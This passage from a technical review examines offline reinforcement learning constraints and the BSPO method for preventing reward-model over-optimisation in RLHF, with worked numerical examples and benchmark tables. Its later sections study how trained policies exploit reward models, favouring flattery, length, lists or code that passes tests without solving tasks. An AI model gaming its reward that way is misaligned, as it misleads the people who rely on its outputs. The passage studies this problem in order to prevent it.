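Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ is too restrictive because it implicitly keeps the policy's whole distribution close to the data. If the behaviour policy is almost random, a policy close to it will be almost random too, even when the data are enough to identify the good actions. They propose a support constraint instead, which allows only actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is at least a threshold ε.

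*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a maze. In the wide rooms, the behaviour policy moves away from the exit 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of four other actions. If those four are equally likely, the correct action has a probability of 5%. In the narrow hallways, the policy always moves towards the goal.

The other numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that in a room the Q-function correctly values the right action at 1 and the others at 0. In a hallway, it overestimates the value of an action that hits the wall, placing it 2 above that of the right action. A learned model of the data gives the wall action a probability of 0.0001. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy, based on these estimates.

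| Setting | Right action in a room | Hitting the wall in a hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the data | 5% | 0.01% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 13% | 0.07% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 28% | 0.5% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 74% | 23% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the policy moves away from the exit 61% of the time, so it tends to stay in the room. At β = 0.25, it makes progress in the room but gets through ten hallway steps without a collision only about 7% of the time. The support constraint allows all five actions in the room and only the right one in the hallway. The KL penalty does badly partly because of the numbers in this example. If the model of the data gave the wall action a probability of one in a hundred million, β = 0.2 would work fairly well in both the room and the hallway.

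In the actual maze, Singh and colleagues tested two methods that keep the policy's distribution close to the data, over a range of strengths. Neither reached the goal, because strong constraints left the policy stuck in the rooms and weak ones let it hit the walls. Their own method, which approximates a support constraint, succeeded 80% of the time.

### The theory and practice of BEAR

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. For a set Π of allowed policies, the shortfall is eventually at most

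γ/(1 − γ)² · [C(Π) · Δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · α(Π)].

Here Δ is the average error that one update adds under the worst allowed policy in each state. C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can move into states that are rare in the data, and α(Π) measures how much value is lost by excluding other policies. Lowering the threshold ε allows more actions, which tends to raise C and reduce α.

Another theorem bounds C for a support constraint. It is at most the behaviour policy's own value multiplied by

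1 + γ(1 − ε)/((1 − γ) · f(ε)),

where f(ε) is the lowest frequency in the data of any state that an allowed policy can reach. With γ = 0.99, f(ε) = 0.001 and a small ε, the factor is about 99,000. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a trade-off exists than a guide to setting the threshold.

The argument for support constraints also requires the Q-function to be fairly accurate on every action above the threshold, including rare ones. Kumar and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption because large neural networks can fit all the training data well. The assumption is less convincing for an action with only a few records.

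The bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR) algorithm enforces the support constraint only approximately. It limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. With only four or five samples, the MMD hardly distinguishes a bell-shaped distribution from a uniform one over the same range. Limiting it therefore restricts the range of actions more than their relative probabilities. The evidence for this comes from simulations rather than a proof.

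On data from partly trained policies, BEAR outperformed BCQ, which often did no better than imitation. Kumar and colleagues also tested BEAR with a KL limit in place of the MMD. The KL version worked well on HalfCheetah but did worse than the MMD version on Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning. *BRAC+* (2021), however, reports that a KL penalty generally did better than the MMD in a different algorithm. On two datasets that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, the MMD version failed to improve on imitation. *BRAC+* attributes this to the MMD's low penalty for actions outside the data when the data contain several distinct kinds of behaviour.

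### An explicit threshold

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the threshold itself. Their method, SPOT, estimates the behaviour policy's density with a generative model and aims to keep the density of the chosen action above ε in every state. Enforcing a separate constraint in every state is impractical, so SPOT constrains the average log-density and then turns this into a penalty. The policy maximises

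Q(s, a) + λ · log b(a|s),

where b is the estimated density and λ sets the strength.

Despite its derivation, SPOT's penalty is soft. It resembles the KL penalty without the term that rewards randomness, so the best policy picks the action with the highest value after the penalty. In the maze example, the penalty for the right action in a room is 2.77λ larger than for the common wrong one, so the policy picks the right action if λ is below 0.36. The penalty for the wall action is 9.2λ, so the policy avoids it if λ is above 0.22. Any λ between 0.22 and 0.36 works in both places. But if the right action had a probability of only 0.5%, no λ would work in both, because SPOT still penalises rarer actions more within the support.

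*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this preference by applying a fixed penalty λ only to actions outside the support. In the example, any λ above 2 would deter the wall action even if the right action was rare, as long as the right action stayed above the threshold.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid evaluating unrecorded actions altogether. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), replaces the maximum in the update with a state value V(s′). It trains V on the estimated values of recorded actions, using the loss

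|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the loss is an ordinary squared error, and V is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded action. In the maze room, where 5% of the actions are worth 1 and the rest 0, V is 0.05 at τ = 0.5, 0.32 at τ = 0.9 and 0.84 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action within the support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that a policy can improve without explicitly maximising over unsupported actions.

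IQL then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage over V. This step does constrain the distribution, and its theoretical solution has the same form as the KL optimum. In the maze example, a strength equivalent to β = 0.1 would put more than 99% of the probability on the right action in a room. The wall action would cause no trouble, because IQL never uses the erroneous estimate of its value.

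Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL's value learning on data from a small maze, with one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A method that estimated the behaviour policy's values and then made a single improvement based on them did poorly, because the values faded too quickly with distance from the goal. IQL's values came close to the optimal values.

### Benchmark results

Most comparisons use D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets. The table gives Wu and colleagues' total normalised scores on nine locomotion datasets and six from AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal. TD3+BC adds a simple imitation term to a standard algorithm. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers each action's estimated value in proportion to its density ratio minus one. The average reduction over the policy's actions is a chi-squared penalty.

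| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 466.7 | 91.6 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 120.2 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 218.0 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 392.4 |
| SPOT | 773.0 | 359.6 |

On locomotion, the simple imitation term does almost as well as IQL. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, the locomotion data include many near-optimal trajectories, whereas the larger AntMaze datasets contain few or none. A policy trained on those datasets has to join parts of different routes, and the imitation term fails almost completely in the medium and large mazes. BCQ and BEAR also scored only about 142 in total on an earlier version of the AntMaze data, so aiming for a support constraint was not enough.

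These scores do not isolate the effect of constraining support rather than distribution. IQL constrains the distribution in its policy step, but much of its AntMaze result comes from how it learns values. Wu and colleagues tuned λ by running policies in the environment, which a developer with only a fixed dataset could not do. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) also found five implementation choices that each lowered IQL's total return by 14% to 17%, compared with SPOT's lead over IQL of about 12% on locomotion.

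### Data that vary by state

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong distribution-based methods often matched support-based ones on D4RL, and that earlier work had taken this to mean support constraints were unnecessary. They attribute the result to D4RL's behaviour policies, which vary by a similar amount in every state, so one penalty strength works for all of them. Driving behaviour varies unevenly, since nearly all drivers stop at a red light but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways. Singh and colleagues prove that when a policy must diverge from the data much more in some states than in others, a penalty with one coefficient may allow little safe improvement, even with the best coefficient.

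CQL raises the estimated value of all recorded actions, including common but poor ones. ReDS modifies CQL by training an additional distribution to find those poor actions and lowering their values, while still penalising actions outside the data. The policy can then differ greatly from the recorded behaviour in a wide room and stay close to it in a hallway.

To test this, they collected new AntMaze data. In the "noisy" datasets, the amount of randomness varies across the maze, and in the "biased" ones, the behaviour policy favours certain routes. The standard deviation of the policy's divergence across states was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data, compared with 2 for the D4RL data.

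| Dataset | BEAR | IQL | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 0 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| Large maze, noisy | 0 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Medium maze, biased | 0 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, biased | 0 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS was clearly better than CQL on the noisy data but not on the biased data. The averages cover only three runs, and all the methods kept their D4RL settings. Robot-arm tasks showed a similar pattern. ReDS raised success from 6.1% to 23.1% on a sorting task with highly uneven data, but made almost no difference on an easier version with more even data (31.2% and 31.4%). BEAR's scores of zero suggest that the way a method approximates support can matter more than the principle of constraining support.

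### What carries over to language models

Reward models and Q-functions both learn from limited data, and maximising either one selects its overestimates. But a reward model learns from human comparisons rather than its own estimates, so its errors need not compound through bootstrapping. An error of δ in a response's score stays at δ, whereas in Q-learning it could grow to 100δ. RLHF may therefore tolerate a looser constraint than offline reinforcement learning. PPO's critic usually does bootstrap, but it learns from new responses, which correct its predictions of the proxy reward.

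Sampling more responses from a language model does not correct the reward model. The reward model gives an overrated response the same high score each time, so more sampling gives the policy more chances to find other responses that it overrates. In the SPOT experiments, by contrast, the environment supplied true rewards, so Wu and colleagues could relax the constraint after offline training. They trained the policy further in the environment while reducing λ to a fifth of its initial value, and its AntMaze total rose from 367.8 to 569.0. In RLHF, a developer would first need to collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model.

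Text probably also has the uneven variability that Singh and colleagues describe. After "Donald" one token may be almost certain, while the first word of a story could be nearly anything. A KL penalty uses the same β in both places. But we can't tell from the robot experiments how much this matters for a language model, whose reference policy is usually much better than the behaviour policies in those datasets.

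The guarantee for support constraints doesn't carry over well to language models. The state is all the text so far, and almost every long text is new, so the lowest state frequency f(ε) is so close to zero that the bound on C is useless. Kumar and colleagues also note that limiting a policy's actions does not directly limit which states it reaches. Language models have the same problem, because a response can be strange even when every token in it is permitted.

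In offline reinforcement learning, one dataset both trains the Q-function and defines the support, but in RLHF the reference policy and the reward model's training responses can define different supports. The extrapolation argument is a reason to use the training responses, as Dai and colleagues do with their behaviour support. But a developer usually has to estimate the distribution of those responses, and Wu and colleagues identify the same kind of estimate as a limitation of SPOT.

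## How does a behaviour-support method keep a policy where its reward model is reliable?

Dai and colleagues designed Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) to keep a policy producing the kind of text its reward model was trained on. BSPO leaves every token available but changes how PPO trains the critic, the network that predicts the reward still to come. When the policy chooses a token that would almost never appear at that point in the reward model's training responses, BSPO trains the critic to value the resulting text at −15, which is lower than any reward otherwise expected. PPO uses the critic to evaluate each token, so the policy should learn to avoid such choices.

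The method uses the framework of offline reinforcement learning. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. Each action adds its token to the text, so the next state is certain. The reward is the reward model's score at the last token and zero at every earlier one.

### A reward model that also predicts text

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep the old layer and add the new one beside it. They train the combined network, which they call ScoreLM, by minimising

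−E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))] − α · E[log b(a|s)].

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, R is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. The first term is the usual loss for a reward model. The second trains the old layer to predict the response tokens in the preference data, and b(a|s) is that layer's estimate of the behaviour policy's probability for token a after text s. The weight α was 0.01. At all three sizes tested, ScoreLM predicted preferences about as accurately as a standard reward model.

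A single pass of ScoreLM over a finished response gives both the score and the behaviour probability of every token, so BSPO needs almost no extra memory or computation. A token counts as unsupported if its behaviour probability is 0.0001 or less, and a response does if it contains at least one such token.

### The floor in the value function

A critic learns by repeating a Bellman update, which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. BSPO makes an exception for unsupported tokens:

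T_b Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if b(a|s) > 0,

T_b Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise.

T_b is the modified update and Q_min is a floor. In the theory, Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ), the total discounted reward from receiving the lowest possible reward, r_min, at every step forever. With r_min = −10 and γ = 0.99, this is −1,000. But a language model receives only one score per response, so its total can't fall below −10. A floor of −15 is therefore low enough.

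By Theorem 1, the update is a contraction. If two critics start with different estimates, each update multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so both converge to the same values. By Theorem 2, an unsupported token then has a value of exactly Q_min, and a supported token has a value between Q_min and its ordinary value. Supported tokens can lose value because the policy may choose an unsupported token later, and the update propagates Q_min back to earlier tokens. If the policy never chooses unsupported tokens, supported tokens keep their ordinary values.

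The policy then improves by choosing the token with the highest value after every text. Unsupported tokens receive a floor value lower than that of any supported token, so the new policy uses only supported tokens. According to Theorem 3, repeating the two steps improves the policy's performance until it is the best policy within the support.

"Performance" in this theorem means proxy reward. The proof does not involve the reward model's accuracy, so the best policy within the support could produce a supported response that the reward model badly overrates. The argument that BSPO prevents over-optimisation therefore depends on a separate empirical claim that reward models score supported responses reliably.

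The promised improvement also has an exception at the start. The proof treats the values of supported tokens as unchanged by the floor, which is true only for a policy that already stays within the support. A language model does not, because its softmax gives every token some probability. In the earlier three-token example, suppose that C is unsupported and the policy chooses B and C half the time each. Its average proxy reward is 3. The first update switches entirely to B, and the proxy reward falls to 1. (The true reward rises from 0 to 1, so here the exception is welcome.)

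Occasional unsupported tokens can also greatly change the values of supported tokens. Suppose a policy chooses an unsupported token one time in a thousand, its responses are 200 tokens long, and a response without unsupported tokens scores 3. About 18% of responses then contain an unsupported token, and with γ = 1 the value of the prompt falls from 3 to about −0.3. Supported values are completely unaffected only in the limit where the policy stops choosing unsupported tokens, although Dai and colleagues describe BSPO as penalising unsupported values without affecting supported ones.

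*Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already defined the same operator and proved matching results for contraction, fixed points and convergence. Dai and colleagues do not cite it. Mao and colleagues also warn that comparing an estimated probability with a threshold requires an extremely precise estimator, and that unlikely actions are the hardest to estimate. Their method avoids this problem because it needs probabilities only for recorded actions, whereas BSPO has to estimate them for whatever the policy has just written. A pretrained language model probably estimates probabilities for text better than the density models in robotics do for movements, but it is least certain about the tokens that matter here.

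### A three-token response

Suppose the policy writes a response of three tokens, which the reward model scores at 6. Other responses to the prompt score about 1. The behaviour probabilities of the three tokens are 0.2, 0.00002 and 0.5, so only the second is unsupported. The pseudo-code of BSPO handles the response in this order:

1. ScoreLM reads the finished response and returns the score and the three probabilities.
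2. PPO uses the current critic to compute an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the token turned out than the critic expected. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.
3. The algorithm updates the critic. The target for the text after the second token is −15. An ordinary critic's target there would be about 6, since the response is about to end with that score.

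The floor therefore influences the policy only in later rounds, once the critic has learned it. Suppose the critic has learned the floor and the same response comes up again. The critic's value is 1 before the second token, which the policy rarely chooses at that point, and −15 after it. With γ = 1, the second token changes the expected reward by −15 − 1 = −16. The third token brings the score of 6, which exceeds the expected −15 by 21.

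PPO normally uses an estimator that also credits a token with part of the later surprises, and a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much. The second token's advantage is then −16 + 21λ.

| λ | Advantage of the unsupported token, ordinary critic | Advantage with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5.5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

PPO strongly discourages the unsupported token at λ = 0, which corresponds to the theorem, but still makes it more likely at λ = 0.95, a common choice. The rise in value at the third token then cancels most of the drop at the second, because the floor applies only to the text immediately after an unsupported token. The floor lowers an unsupported token's advantage by (1 − λ) times the gap between the ordinary value and the floor. Here the gap is 21, so at λ = 0.95 the reduction is only about one point of reward.

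The floor is a finite penalty, so a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh it. Dai and colleagues do not report λ, so it is hard to tell how strong the penalty was in their experiments. The penalty may not need to be very strong. If the response had scored 1 like the others, the second token's advantage at λ = 0.95 would have been −0.8, which is enough to discourage unsupported tokens that bring no extra reward.

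The pseudo-code has another gap at the end of a response. It trains no value for the text after the last token, so if that token is unsupported, it does not receive the floor value unless the actual program handles it separately. A response containing only the opener "Solution" could avoid the floor value this way, because its only unlikely token is the stop at the end.

### Does support predict accurate scores?

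To test the link between support and accuracy, Dai and colleagues collected the responses that ordinary PPO generated during training. They paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model gave the same response the higher score. The table gives the proxy's accuracy in three runs with different random seeds.

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
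|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

On supported responses, the proxy was wrong about a quarter of the time, roughly the same as on its ordinary test set. On unsupported responses, it was only moderately better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The proportion of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

Two other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Unsupported responses tend to come from later in training, when PPO has been selecting for responses that the proxy overrates. By then the proxy probably scores nearly every new response above the initial model's, so its accuracy is close to the proportion of new responses that are actually better. Over-optimisation lowers that proportion. Unsupported responses also tend to be longer, because each additional token is another chance to leave the support.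 If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses contain an unsupported token, compared with about 39% of 500-token responses. PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length during training. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of similar length from the same stage of training would separate these explanations, but Dai and colleagues do not report this comparison.

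*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) provides some evidence that reward models do not always score familiar text reliably. It studied policies trained with DPO at several values of β, and measured familiarity by the distance, in the reward model's internal representation, between a response and the average of a sample of training responses. At each higher value of β tested, the policy's responses were closer to that average, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about their scores. The paper suggests that the disagreement comes from low diversity in the responses, not from their distance to the training data.

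This is only indirect evidence about BSPO. Disagreement within an ensemble isn't the same as error. Distance from an average is also a cruder measure than token probabilities, since a response can be close to the average and still contain a very unlikely token. The accuracy figures above matter more because they are the only direct evidence that behaviour support identifies reliable scores.

### Gold reward compared with five baselines

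Human evaluation throughout training would be expensive, so Dai and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard. They trained it from Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They then used it to relabel 30,000 examples and trained three proxy reward models on them, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy started from Alpaca-7B, and training lasted three epochs.

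They compared BSPO with five other methods:

- PPO with no KL penalty.
- PPO with a KL penalty on each token.
- Constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near the level at which over-optimisation began in earlier trial runs.
- An ensemble of four reward models that uses the lowest of their scores.
- An ensemble of four reward models that uses the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

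With each of the three proxies, BSPO raised both the proxy and gold rewards throughout training and reached the highest gold reward. Most baselines over-optimised. The ensembles probably failed because their four members differed only in their random seeds and could overrate the same unfamiliar responses. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing.

The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the baselines as over-optimisation set in, but stayed low under BSPO. This confirms that the floor changed the policy's behaviour, whatever value λ had. Because BSPO penalises those tokens directly, the low count alone does not show that they cause over-optimisation. The gold reward also kept rising under BSPO, which is stronger evidence that they do.

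The most direct comparison of BSPO with the usual KL penalty, which was run at several coefficients, plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial policy. Gold reward began to fall in the KL-penalised runs at divergences where it was still rising for BSPO. Dai and colleagues conclude that the region near the initial policy and the region where the reward model is accurate have different shapes, so a KL penalty has to keep the policy in the small area where the two overlap.

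A support constraint and a KL penalty can treat the same policy differently. Suppose a policy becomes certain, at each of 20 positions, of a supported token that had a reference probability of 1%. Its KL divergence is 20 · log 100, or about 92 nats, although it never uses an unsupported token. Always using a token with a reference probability of one in a million at a single position adds only 13.8 nats, and that token may well be unsupported. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the second change would usually prevent the first.

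The comparison may not be purely between a floor and a KL penalty, because BSPO's pseudo-code also adds a KL penalty to the reward. Dai and colleagues say they kept this part of standard RLHF because it is compatible with their method. They also say the comparison with the KL-only method was fair, but they list no KL coefficient among their settings. If the BSPO runs included a penalty, the result is still useful, but it shows that adding a floor to a KL penalty helps, not that a floor can replace the penalty. It would also resemble the result for NLPO, whose mask helped only when combined with the KL penalty.

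The BSPO runs sampled text at a temperature of 1.2 with no truncation. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so a token that is 10,000 times less likely than the top choice at the standard temperature of 1 becomes only about 2,150 times less likely at 1.2. This makes unsupported tokens more common, which may favour a method that penalises them. Dai and colleagues also do not explain how they matched the smallest proxy's token probabilities to the policy's tokens. That proxy is based on GPT-2, which divides text into different tokens from Alpaca-7B.

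The gold model was trained on the same dataset as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error would seem to have improved. The gold model also has to extrapolate when a policy's responses fall outside the UltraFeedback distribution. BSPO stays closer to that distribution than the other methods, so the gold model's scores are probably more reliable for BSPO's responses than for theirs.

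### Thresholds, floors and noisy labels

Dai and colleagues repeated the training with five thresholds for support. At 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, BSPO avoided over-optimisation and found good policies, but at 0.001 and 0.0000001 the policy improved more slowly. They suggest that the highest threshold wrongly excluded some ordinary tokens and that the lowest allowed some unfamiliar ones.

This hundredfold range partly addresses the warning about density estimates, because a tenfold error in a token's behaviour probability would often not matter. The result at the lowest threshold is a little puzzling, though, because BSPO turns into PPO with whatever KL penalty it retains as the threshold approaches zero. One might then expect over-optimisation to return, not just slower progress. Either a threshold of one in ten million still catches the most harmful tokens, or something else in the setup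 was restraining the policy.

When the lowest reward was −10, floors of −10, −15, −20 and −25 gave similar training curves. This would be expected if the values were exact, since a token valued below every alternative is never the best choice, however far below it is. It is also consistent with a high λ, since at λ = 0.95, lowering the floor from −15 to −25 reduces an unsupported token's advantage by only another half a point.

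Two further experiments made the reward model worse. The first corrupted 15% of the preference labels for the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. All the methods reached lower gold rewards, but BSPO still avoided over-optimisation and did better than the baselines. The second used AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset with 20,000 relabelled examples, on which the proxy was less accurate. PPO and the lowest-score ensemble over-optimised earlier than before, and only BSPO kept improving on both the proxy and gold rewards.

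Random label noise is a fairly mild test because it weakens the reward model's preferences without pushing them consistently in a wrong direction. Real annotators, by contrast, may share a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Both that bias and the text that benefits from it would be present throughout the training responses.

### GPT-4o as the judge

For a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback's preferences, without relabelling by a gold model. It predicted 82.9% of the test preferences correctly. They then trained policies with PPO, the lowest-score ensemble and BSPO, and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table gives Elo scores, which summarise all the comparisons between policies, and each policy's win rate against the initial Alpaca-7B.

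| Policy | Training steps | Elo | Wins against initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0 | 1178 | – |
| PPO | 79 | 1182 | 50.8% |
| PPO | 158 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 79 | 1202 | 53.2% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 158 | 1195 | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 79 | 1225 | 57.5% |
| BSPO | 158 | 1254 | 61.5% |

At 158 steps, BSPO won 63.1% of its comparisons with PPO and 56.8% of those with the ensemble. Most of the win rates are multiples of 1/252 or 1/504, which suggests that the test set had about 250 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. BSPO's leads over PPO and the initial model are well outside that margin, while its lead over the ensemble is about two standard errors. PPO's decline, which Dai and colleagues call severe, is less certain, because the later version still won 47.4% of its comparisons with the earlier one.

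The test has no KL-penalised baseline, so it doesn't address the main comparison. The PPO baseline, which had little restraint, was also weak, barely improving on Alpaca-7B even at its better checkpoint. BSPO was still improving at 158 steps, so the test doesn't show whether longer training would have led to over-optimisation.

Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with DPO. DPO won 66% of its comparisons with Alpaca-7B but only 26% with BSPO. A version of DPO with an added imitation term won 71% and 30%, respectively. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to reinforcement learning's ability to explore new responses, so it is weak evidence about the floor. It does suggest that the behaviour support still allowed BSPO to find better responses than DPO learned to produce.

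### Mislearned preferences and unfamiliar prompts

BSPO depends on a reward model that has learned people's preferences properly, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct one that hasn't. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes such a failure, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. As a result, the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed. Apologies are common in assistants' responses, so a test of token probabilities would be unlikely to flag them.

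Dai and colleagues mention unfamiliar prompts as another limit. Developers may run reinforcement learning on prompts unlike those in the preference data, such as medical questions when the reward model learned mostly from general conversation. The reward model may be unable to reliably score any response to some of these prompts. The behaviour probabilities may not reveal this problem, because b(a|s) measures how likely a token is given the preceding text, not how likely that text is. A language model predicts plausible next tokens even on a topic missing from its fine-tuning data, so a fluent medical answer could pass the threshold at every token.

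This weakness follows from defining support token by token. A joint model of prompts and responses could in principle detect an unfamiliar prompt, but the developer would then have to decide how to handle it. If every possible answer received the minimum reward, training would not favour any answer over another. It would make more sense to remove the prompt from training or collect human comparisons for it.

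### Changing the constraint or the reward model

No independent replication of BSPO seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use other methods to keep the policy and the reward model matched.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that constraints on token probabilities restrict the policy too much and worsen results. It trains a reward model with a compressed internal representation of each response, and constrains the distribution of responses in that representation. Two differently worded responses can then count as similar if the reward model represents them similarly. The objection applies more clearly to a KL penalty than to BSPO, which doesn't penalise the policy for redistributing probability among supported tokens. However, BSPO would penalise a good response for a single unusual word, such as a rare name, while a constraint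 on the internal representation might not. Such a constraint does rely on the reward model to determine which responses are alike, and the findings of *Pessimism's Paradox* suggest that closeness in this sense doesn't always mean agreement about the score.

Retraining the reward model is another option. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation as a mismatch between the policy that produced the reward model's training responses and the current policy. Its method periodically retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, without new human labels, and gives more weight to responses that the current policy is now more likely to produce. The method significantly outperformed the baselines in summarisation and chatbot tasks.

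Reweighting cannot help if the policy has moved to responses that the dataset never contained, because there are no comparisons of those responses to reweight. If only a few comparisons resemble the current policy's responses, those few will dominate the training. Reweighting also requires the original policy's probability for every training response, which a developer may not have for data collected from other models. BSPO avoids this requirement by estimating the behaviour policy from the responses.

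*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that change as the policy learns. The reward model adapts to these changes during training, so the policy can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern. In principle this could address the apology problem, which BSPO does not. But BSPO's convergence theorem requires a fixed reward function, so it would not apply to a reward model that changes during training. A developer combining the two methods would also have to decide whether the support should change with the reward model.

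## What can a policy still exploit without leaving the support?

A support constraint helps only if the reward model's worst errors are on unlikely outputs. Reward models can overrate long answers, flattery, neat formatting and code that passes the available tests without solving the task, and a reference policy may produce any of these fairly often. Even in the BSPO experiments, the proxy reward model was wrong on about a quarter of supported responses. A policy can also combine tokens that the constraint allows individually into a response that the reference policy would almost never write.

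### A blind spot with a reference probability of 0.2

Suppose the reference probabilities in the three-token example are 0.5 for the dull answer A, 0.3 for the good answer B and 0.2 for the overrated answer C. The true rewards are still 0, 1 and −1. A mask at 0.0001 now removes nothing, so adding it to a KL penalty has no effect. The table compares the KL penalty, a support constraint used alone and a density-ratio cap of 2 in two cases, one where C keeps its proxy reward of 5 and one where C's proxy reward is 1.1, just above B's 1.

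| Setting | C's share (scored 5) | Average true reward | C's share (scored 1.1) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 0.10 | 20% | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 39% | −0.13 | 22% | 0.11 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 96% | −0.93 | 31% | 0.11 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | almost 100% | −1.00 | 49% | 0.00 |
| Support constraint alone | 100% | −1.00 | 100% | −1.00 |
| Density-ratio cap of 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 40% | 0.20 |

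When C scores 5, the KL penalty does little to stop the policy from choosing it. The penalty for always choosing C is β log(1/0.2), or 1.6β, compared with 13.8β when C was a one-in-a-million token. Training makes the policy worse than the reference at every β.

When C scores 1.1, the soft penalty keeps the policy using all three answers, because C's lead over B is too small to outweigh the penalty for concentrating on C. A support constraint alone adds no such penalty, so the policy can put all its probability on C however small the lead is. The cap does best in both cases, but only because it is very tight. At a cap of 5, C could again have all the probability.

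### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found exploits of this kind in real training runs. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size predicted held-out preferences about equally well, but they disagreed about the responses that a trained policy produced. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed most.

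Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models caught more errors than ensembles that shared a pretraining run. With the largest reward models and best-of-N sampling, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models.

Neither kind of ensemble caught errors that all its members made. In the preference data for an assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against a separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

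Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate wrongly in the same way on text far from their training data. This may explain the long summaries, but it fits the lists less well, because each list was a familiar kind of response. Only the frequency of lists was new, and a support constraint applies to each output separately. Behaviour support would probably also have allowed the lists, since the reward models had trained on many of them. If the starting policy also wrote lists 8% of the time and training changed nothing else, the KL divergence would be only about 0.6 nats.

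A tight KL limit may favour exploits within the support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, and found that models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove over-optimisation.

### Over-optimisation under best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling can only return one of N responses sampled from the reference policy, so it is a good test of exploits that are not extremely rare under that policy. Its density ratio to the reference policy is at most N, so at N = 1,000, bad responses can make up a tenth of its output only if they make up at least one in 10,000 of the reference policy's samples.

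Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements. As N grew, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold reward closely followed

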